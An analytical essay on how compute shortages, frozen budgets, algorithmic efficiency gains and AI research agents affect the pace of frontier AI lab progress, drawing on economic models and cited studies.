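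Serving customers takes compute away from the next model. Amodei argued that a lab that only served its current models would soon fall behind and lose its customers, while one that only did research would have no revenue to help it raise money or buy compute. Rao says Anthropic will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. A lab can probably go below such a level for a few months without losing many customers, but delaying its next model may hurt it later.

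A lab has reason to move chips from research to serving customers when investors pull back but customers don't, and this slows progress. If customers pull back, the lab can use the chips that served them to speed up research for a while, even as it runs out of money.

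## How much research slows when compute is cut

A lab that moves a third of its chips from research to serving customers will probably lose less than a third of its progress, because its researchers can drop their least promising experiments, run others at a smaller scale and think harder before they run anything. How much a shortage of compute slows AI depends largely on how much researchers can make up for it in these ways.

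### Why research needs chips

To find out whether a change improves a model, researchers usually have to train one model with the change and one without it, because nobody can reliably predict the result on paper. These tests are a large part of why final training runs use only a minority of R&D compute.

Labs can limit spending by running small experiments. If a final run of 10²⁶ operations costs $225 million, an experiment a thousandth of that size costs about $225,000. With $1 billion, a lab could run about 4,400 experiments of that size, 440 at a hundredth of full size, or four at full size.

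But small experiments can understate how much a new design helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared two designs for language models: the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time, and the transformer, which began to replace it in 2017 and processes many pieces at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of 2017, they estimated the gap at about 77 times. A lab that had tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen that it was better but underestimated its advantage about tenfold.

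Small training runs have also produced a bad rule for large ones. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues calculated how developers should divide extra compute between a bigger network and more training text, and they recommended too little text. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the study. The rule did little harm at that size but more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023.

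The transformer and the corrected rule together account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The models they trained had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. Most of the other improvements they tested helped small and larger models about equally, so a lab can find similar ones with little compute. A lab with half the compute might keep finding these improvements but miss an advance as important as the transformer.

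*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reading of the same history. Labs may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stayed scarce for years, they might look for methods that suit small runs instead, as academic labs already do to some extent.

### Researchers and compute as inputs

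Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. For AI research, the inputs are labor L and research compute K, and a common form of the function is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is total research effort and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to zero, research needs chips and researchers in a fixed ratio, such as 100 chips per researcher, and a researcher without chips adds nothing. If σ is very large, enough extra researchers can always make up for missing chips. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

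The table shows how research effort changes when a lab loses half its compute, if compute and labor start with equal weight. The last column assumes the lab also gets ten times as much research labor, perhaps from AI.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half the compute, same labor | Half the compute, ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 95% |
| 1 | 71% | 224% |
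| 2.58 | 73% | 411% |

A lab that keeps its researchers but adds none loses between 27 and 50 percent of its research effort. The elasticity makes only a moderate difference to this loss, but it largely determines whether more labor can make up for it. At an elasticity of 1, the loss rises from 21 to 37 percent as the weight on compute rises from one third to two thirds.

Halving a lab's research budget slows research more than halving its compute. If the budget halves while wages and chip rents stay the same, the lab does best in this model by halving both labor and compute, because the best mix depends only on relative prices. Research effort then halves, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two. The ability to substitute labor for compute therefore helps a lab that has cash but can't get chips, such as Anthropic in late 2026, much more than one that has run out of cash.

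Halving research effort may reduce the pace of progress by less than half, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work and wait for one another's results. If the pace is proportional to the square root of effort, halving effort lowers the pace by 29 percent.

### Two answers from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how labs responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024, so a lab that could easily replace researchers with compute should have bought much more compute per researcher. The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

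Whitfill and Wu collected data on headcounts, pay, chip rents and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which implies that the two are strong substitutes.

They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments get more expensive as models grow, even when each calculation gets cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments nearly perfect complements. A lab with half the compute and ten times the labor would do four times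 as much research as before by the first estimate, but only about half as much by the second.

The data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which would make the rest about nine times as large. An error in the one-third assumption would bias the estimates if its proportional size changed from year to year, but not if it stayed constant.

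The estimate based on large experiments is especially vulnerable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and a regression that holds training compute constant can only compare headcounts. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and a value below 1 implies complements.

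Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and compute and measure the results. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why compute might matter less than it seems

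Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers an extreme case in which AI improves AI algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating on existing hardware. If this can happen, a lab whose compute has stopped growing might still advance rapidly.

Skeptics often borrow an elasticity from another industry, such as an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing. With equal weights, that estimate implies that even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers could make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as they do today. Davidson finds such a low ceiling implausible because researchers with unlimited time could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the system, options with no real equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity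 between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 30 times today's speed or higher.

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close to frontier size, and that better algorithms don't let a lab run more of these because they also raise the level of the frontier. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

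This is good evidence against the view that labor and large experiments are perfect complements. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress in that decade came from using a few older ideas at larger scale, so it could have stayed steady even while researchers made fewer new discoveries.

The main open question is still how large the necessary experiments are. In the LessWrong comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson accepted another argument for weak bottlenecks, that the ratio of labor to compute has varied enormously without either becoming a hard limit, but added that this argument is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments. More than a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute as mixed and finds it unclear whether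 experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs.

Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks, defining such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. Even at an elasticity in Davidson's preferred range, a lab that lost half its compute and added no labor would still lose about 30 percent of its research effort.

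### Slower growth and smaller budgets

Frontier labs' compute has been growing severalfold a year, so a funding shortage may slow its growth without reducing the amount they have. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how slower growth would affect the time horizon, a measure of AI capability developed by the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

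In their model, compute improves AI both through larger training runs and through experiments that lead to better algorithms. They assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. If human researchers are added to the model as an input, time horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

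They checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight language models that each use the same methods at different sizes. Time horizons rose with training compute at a fairly constant proportional rate, though they leveled off somewhat among the largest models.

One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The slowdown delays the arrival of AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. If the AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years, because more of the necessary progress takes place in the slow years. The forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, based on models released through 2025, so it is more useful for showing how delays build up than for predicting dates.

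In this model, a single loss of compute sets a lab back much less than a lasting slowdown in compute growth. Suppose a lab's compute normally doubles every seven months. If the lab loses half its chips once and then resumes its normal growth, it eventually settles about seven months behind where it would have been. If its compute growth rate halves instead, it falls further behind every year.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers another way to compare the level of compute with its growth. Gan calibrated the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, rather than estimating it from data. The scenario starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of a lab's compute going to research, that progress takes 18 months.

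Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of research compute. Four times the compute therefore gives twice the capacity, and capacity doubles every 12 months. If a lab uses a share x of its compute for research instead of one half, the number of months T it needs is given by

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

For a lab that halves its research share to one quarter, the right side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586, so T is 22.1 months. Halving research compute delays the lab by only about four months because compute keeps growing. At full speed, the lab does about 45 percent of its research in the last six months, and a delayed lab has even more compute for the work that remains.

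The calculation can be extended to slower compute growth, but those results are not Gan's. At full speed, the lab does as much research in 18 months as it could do in 31.7 months at its starting capacity. If its compute stops growing on the first day, the same research takes about 32 months. In the table, the column for doubling every 6 months uses Gan's assumptions, and the other two columns are the extension.

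| Share of compute used for research | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 12 months | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 18 months | 22.5 months | 31.7 months |
| One quarter | 22.1 months | 28.7 months | 44.8 months |

Stopping compute growth delays the lab by about 14 months, more than three times as long as halving its research share does. If its compute kept doubling every six months, the lab would have to lose 88 percent of its research compute on the first day to be delayed as long. Stopping growth would still cause the longer delay if research capacity grew in proportion to compute rather than to its square root. In that case, if the full-speed period still took 18 months, halving the share would stretch it to about 23 months and stopping growth to about 61.

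Financial trouble can lower the level of a lab's compute or slow its growth. If a neocloud can't finance a data center, its customer's compute grows more slowly. A lab that moves chips from research to paying customers cuts its research compute at once, but it can move the chips back later. In Gan's scenario, a year of canceled data centers could slow research more than a fairly large shift of chips to customers.

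The two models give different results if compute never grows again. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, the growth rate of time horizons gradually falls toward zero. In Gan's scenario, the lab still finishes, because better AI makes research more productive, and by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only compute limits algorithmic progress. How much AI labor can achieve without more compute again depends on how well it can substitute for compute.

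### Agents that save compute and use it

AI agents can do research work, and a lab can add agents much faster than it can hire people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI agents choose experiments. It set eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or improving an existing model, with a budget of 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The AI being tested designed experiments for a separate coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt at each task from 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget.

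Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Some of this gain may come from better predictions, since a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' predictions were about halfway in accuracy between assuming the next score will equal the last one and the best that random variation allows.

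On experiments like these, switching from a human expert to Opus 5.5 helps about as much as having 2.3 times the chips. The tasks were more convenient than frontier research, since they all fit on one chip and had quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no newly invented components. The human experts didn't invent any either, so the benchmark provides little evidence about who would find the next transformer or how much compute it would take.

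Agents also need chips to run on. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, and at most $100 of that was for the H100. The rest paid for inference by the agents, including the coding agent, so inference cost more than the experiments.

More thinking can save experimental compute, but it isn't always worth the price. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38 percent, though the confidence interval included zero, and the total cost rose by 53 percent. That is a poor trade when the experiments cost $100, but if they cost millions of dollars, the same amount of thinking would add almost nothing to the total cost.

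Agents already use a lot of compute at OpenAI. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. At $2.50 an hour, $600 would rent ten H100s for a day. Agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier announcement in which OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

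OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although they also had more compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. An episode in August suggests that its researchers had more work to run than compute to run it on. After security restrictions on its Astra model, the compute assigned to models of that class for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

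If agents improved AI fast enough, progress could accelerate even with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They get about 9 percent when they use the speedup reported by Anthropic's staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. They also describe a METR study in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while additional human labor kept producing gains for longer.

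Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the 9 percent figure leaves out the compute that agents save by choosing better experiments. Counting those savings could put a fully automated lab above the threshold under most of the assumptions they consider. But if a third of research spending still goes to people, progress stops being self-sustaining once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the spending.

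Agents can thus make a lab more or less dependent on compute. Suppose they give a lab ten times as much research labor, setting aside the chips they run on. If the elasticity is 0.5, halving the lab's compute now cuts its research effort by 48 percent, compared with 33 percent before it had the agents, because labor has become abundant and compute limits the research. If the elasticity is 2.58, the cut shrinks from 27 percent to 11 percent.

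Choosing better experiments, by contrast, gets more research from the same compute. If the agents in the example with an elasticity of 0.5 also make experiments 2.3 times as efficient, the lab can lose half its compute and still do about twice as much research as it did before it had agents. However, it would do 45 percent less than a rival that has the same agents and all its chips.

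## Whether efficiency gains make up for a smaller budget

A lab whose budget stops growing can still train better models every year, because chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to get the same result with fewer calculations. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, takes both into account. Physical compute is the money a lab spends multiplied by what each dollar buys, so

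effective compute = budget × chip performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

The growth rates multiply in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The cost trend is steeper than the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues found in data ending in 2023. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Since

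3.5 × 1.49 × 2.5 ≈ 13,

effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. With a frozen budget the first factor is 1, and effective compute grows 3.7-fold.

With a frozen budget, effective compute therefore doubles every 6.3 months instead of every 3.2, or about half as fast. A lab whose budget is halved once and then held steady returns to its old level of effective compute after about six months. Its budget would have to shrink by 73 percent every year to keep its effective compute from growing.

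Efficiency gains don't help a lab with a frozen budget keep up with rivals if the rivals get the same gains. If the rivals' budgets keep growing 3.5-fold a year, they will have 12 times the lab's effective compute after two years, however fast efficiency improves.

Gains from better chips are also less dependable than an annual average suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which covers chips sold from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use purchase prices, so a lab that rents chips benefits only if its provider passes on the savings, and rental prices were rising in early 2026. Google gets more for its money than most buyers. At the end of 2025, its TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's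 GB300, but only at the price Google itself pays to have the chips made.

Rated chip speed may understate the gain for running models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's average error in predicting the next word of a text fell 700-fold between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026. The seventh root of 700 is about 2.5, so by this measure efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year.

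The method needs several models that perform about equally well and have published or estimated training compute, and few such models exist. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, instead fits an equation relating performance to network size, training data and date, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Its estimate, which became the standard figure, is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

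Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the evidence and is fairly critical of the earlier work. That work's equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of running a model that reaches a given test score. That price fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and companies undercut one another. To remove those effects, the study looks only at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and adjusts for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining drop is about threefold a year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model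 Development?*, analyzed 809 models and found that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or somewhat more than threefold a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, based only on models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. According to Ho's review, the author's overall guess is now about 20-fold.

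| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text | about 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Test score, cost of running the model | about 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Test score, training compute | more than 3× |
| MIRI | Test score, cheapest model so far | 60× at first, later about 20× |
| Anson Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | Capability, all stages of training | 10×, probably between 2× and 50× |

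Distillation probably explains some of the spread. A distilled model reaches a good score with little training compute, and these studies usually leave out the compute used to train the model it learned from. Catching up therefore appears to take less compute than it would without the leader's model. But Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

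Tadepalli's average gives half its weight to the price-based estimate, which is threefold, and splits the rest among three training-based estimates. Two of those are close to 2.5-fold or threefold. The third is only 1.09-fold, for a reason that matters to a lab on a tight budget.

### Gains that need a large budget

A plot of a model's avoidable error against its training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, is usually close to a straight line. If a new method shifts the line without changing its slope, every lab saves the same percentage of compute. If the method makes the line steeper, the percentage saved grows with the size of the run.

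*Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes the first kind, in which the slope stays fixed. The paper also tested versions in which the slope could change, but the data gave little reason to prefer them. Gundlach and colleagues trained models to test whether the slope changes, and their transformer's line was clearly steeper than their LSTM's.

The researchers began with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM at this small scale, but the researchers measured a gain of only 7.9 times with all the changes together.

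For training runs at the scale of 2023, about 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The gain is the product of three factors: 352 for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, 3.7 for the corrected rule for dividing compute between network size and training text, and 2.6 for everything else in the calculation. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold they allow for ten years of better hardware.

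A frontier developer could have gained more than a hundred times as much improvement from the same published ideas as someone training tiny models.

The researchers also calculate how the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes as training runs get bigger. The advantage grows by a factor of 2.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 63 percent a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This growth requires no new inventions. A lab that trains larger transformers each year will record rising efficiency relative to the LSTM, while its efficiency relative to last year's transformer stays the same. If its budget freezes, most of that recorded progress stops.

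The part of the gain that a lab would have received at any scale is a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, which gives the figure of 1.09-fold a year.

The estimate is almost certainly too low as a forecast. Ho objects that it extrapolates from small models across about five orders of magnitude, and the slopes might change over that range. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, for which the researchers rely on other people's rough estimates. They also stop before recent advances in reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models improved a lot in the year before the review even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

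Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the efficiency gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs, yet tenfold annual progress would make the later model a million times as efficient. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate much of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they care about. These changes help explain the fast progress, but they are only a partial help to a lab that is short of cash, because some of the gains have to be paid for. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Ho.

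### What a frozen budget does under each estimate

The table combines the cost and chip trends with three values for algorithmic efficiency. The last two columns show how long it would take to reach 1,000 times today's effective compute, an arbitrary target because nobody knows how much AGI would need.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth, rising budget | Growth, frozen budget | Time to 1,000×, rising | Time to 1,000×, frozen |
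|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09× (gains available at any scale) | 5.7× | 1.6× | 4.0 years | 14.2 years |
| 2.5× (Tadepalli's average) | 13× | 3.7× | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 52× | 15× | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

Freezing the budget delays the result by less than a year if Ho is right, but by ten years on the most pessimistic reading of Gundlach and colleagues. Both estimates are defensible enough that the argument about whether efficiency can replace money is largely about the length of this delay.

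The frozen-budget columns probably overstate growth in effective compute for another reason. They assume that researchers keep finding improvements at the past rate, but that rate depended on a fast-growing workforce. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at frontier labs grows about 2.4-fold a year and that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If the number of researchers stopped growing everywhere, with no duplicated work and no help from AI, the annual efficiency gain would fall from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. With chips improving as before, effective compute would grow 13-fold over the three years instead of 52-fold.

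AI agents may make up for a smaller budget if they can do enough of the research without needing much more compute for experiments. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability, because the historical data behind it are so noisy.

When only one lab freezes its budget, the effect on its methods is milder, because other labs keep hiring and some of what they learn spreads beyond them.

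### Cheaper to match, dearer to lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Over the same years, the largest AI projects became far more expensive. Whether AI is getting cheaper or more expensive therefore depends on whether the comparison holds model quality constant.

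Suppose the best model of 2026 costs $1 billion to train. At the rates above, with Tadepalli's figure for algorithms, the gap between the two costs grows quickly.

| Years from now | Cost of matching the 2026 model | Cost of the best new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $270 million | $3.5 billion |
| 2 | $72 million | $12 billion |
| 3 | $19 million | $43 billion |

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models. Among major developers, the least compute any of them used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years. The drop is almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Meanwhile, the compute used for the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for about 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. The researchers conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if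 compute stops growing at its past rate.

The paper's data end in March 2025, and its compute figures are calculated from network size and the amount of training text, so they miss most of the later training stages that have since become important. A lab may therefore have more ways to improve a model without enlarging the first training stage than the 80 to 90 percent figure suggests, though the later stages also use compute.

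### A tenfold gain for a rich lab and a poor one

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can achieve better performance with the money it already has (the performance effect).

In this example, a rich lab can spend $1 billion on a training run and a poor one can spend $10 million. Better chips and methods then make training ten times as efficient. The table shows what each lab's model would have cost to train before the gain.

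| | Before | After a tenfold gain for both | After a gain that depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich lab | $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Poor lab | $10 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Ratio | 100 | 100 | about 490 |

In the middle column, the access effect lets the poor lab train a model that previously required a $100 million budget. The rich lab's model also improves, through the performance effect, to a level no lab had reached before. The poor lab needs another tenfold efficiency gain to match the rich lab's original model. With frozen budgets and efficiency growing 3.7-fold a year, each tenfold gain takes about 21 months, so the poor lab stays three and a half years behind.

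The last column shows the case where the gain comes from a method like the transformer, whose advantage shrinks by a factor of 2.2 for every tenfold reduction in compute. The poor lab's runs are a hundred times smaller, so its gain is only twofold, and it falls further behind the richer lab even though it is better off than before.

Returns to compute diminish, so a 100-fold gap in effective compute produces a much smaller gap in performance. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) models avoidable error as inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.063. If the rich lab's avoidable error starts at 100, the poor lab's is 134. A tenfold gain in effective compute for both lowers these to about 86 and 116, so the difference shrinks from 34 points to about 29. For a customer who wants letters drafted, the poor lab's model may soon be good enough. Pilz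 and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where software passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving the leaders little room to stay ahead.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that low-budget models will catch up with the frontier in the long run. This prediction does not depend on whether efficiency gains grow with scale, but it does require some improvements to keep spreading throughout the industry. If leading labs keep most of their methods secret, catching up could take much longer.

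A lab with a smaller budget is at a particular disadvantage in a race to AGI, because the race is for a capability nobody has yet. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to discover new capabilities first, and small differences in performance can matter a lot when labs compete for a single prize. Efficiency gains would eventually bring AGI within the smaller budget too (the access effect), but anyone who believes the winner takes all would consider that too late.

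Running a good model becomes cheap much sooner than training one. Frontier performance has become available on consumer hardware within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A developer that can download someone else's model doesn't have to wait three and a half years to use it.

### When cheaper compute raises spending

A lab that needs less compute for each result may still spend more in total. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Axios applied the idea to AI in April 2026, writing that compute was getting cheaper but usage was growing faster, so total spending rose.

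Whether spending rises when the price falls depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If usage is proportional to price raised to the power of −ε, spending is proportional to price raised to the power of 1 − ε. When the price falls to a tenth, usage rises 32-fold and spending triples if ε is 1.5, but usage triples and spending falls by two thirds if ε is 0.5.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that ε is above 1 for AI because customers change what they build when the price falls. A company that once asked a model a single question can now afford an agent that reasons at length, remembers more and uses other software, which multiplies the calculations per task. They use a mathematical model and a simulation to show how total spending could rise, but they don't measure whether it does.

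The effect disappears for a buyer with a fixed budget. A customer who sets aside $1 million a year for AI will buy ten times as much when the price falls to a tenth, and will still spend $1 million. Similarly, a lab that has borrowed all it can will get more for its money as efficiency improves, but will spend the same amount.

Cheaper compute doesn't necessarily raise spending in the raffle either. The amount each lab wants to spend, V(N − 1)/N², doesn't depend on the price of compute. If a dollar buys every lab ten times as many tickets, each lab's chance of winning stays the same, and none has a reason to change its spending. Spending would rise only if the gain also raised V, the value labs place on the prize, for instance by making AGI look closer.

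If demand responds strongly to cheaper inference, a lab with millions of users earns more revenue and can spend more. A research startup with no product earns nothing from the extra demand but pays more to rent chips because of it. This Jevons effect cancels part of the startup's efficiency gain.

### Replacing money with better methods

In the raffle model, an efficiency gain that every lab shares leaves the odds unchanged, but a gain that only one lab has can change them a lot. If three labs spend $50 billion each and one of them secretly becomes ten times as efficient, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 83 percent, the same as if it had spent $500 billion.

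Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much as others out of the same compute when they train smaller models. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range used compute about 41 times as well as one near the bottom. Some of the difference comes from specialization, since a model tuned for the kind of question on the test will look efficient. Some may also come from using larger models to teach smaller ones.

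A lab with a smaller budget can keep up if its methods are far enough ahead. How far ahead they need to be depends on how quickly other labs' methods improve.

| Lab's budget compared with its rivals' | Lead needed if methods improve 2.5× a year | Lead needed if they improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 9 months | 4 months |
| One tenth | 30 months | 12 months |
| One hundredth | 5 years | 2 years |

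A nine-month lead is long but perhaps possible, and Anthropic stayed at the frontier in 2025 while spending less than half as much as OpenAI on compute. Secrecy makes a lead easier to keep. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. However, researchers change employers, and rivals often find the same idea independently. A 30-month lead would have to last despite both, and a lab with a tenth of the compute would have trouble even testing the methods that work only at large scale.

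These leads apply when the budgets stay in proportion. If the lab's budget is frozen while its rivals' budgets keep growing 3.5-fold a year, it has to extend its lead by 16 months every year at the slower rate of improvement, and by six or seven months at the faster one.

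## What developers with small budgets have achieved

A developer with a small budget can copy what the leaders have done or look for something they have missed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies have mostly copied, with some inventions of their own, and their models stay within months of the frontier. A few startups led by well-known researchers are trying new ideas instead.

### Why a follower pays less

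In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. The company published little about how it worked, but rivals now knew that such a model was possible. Several had their own within months, some using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Earlier, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

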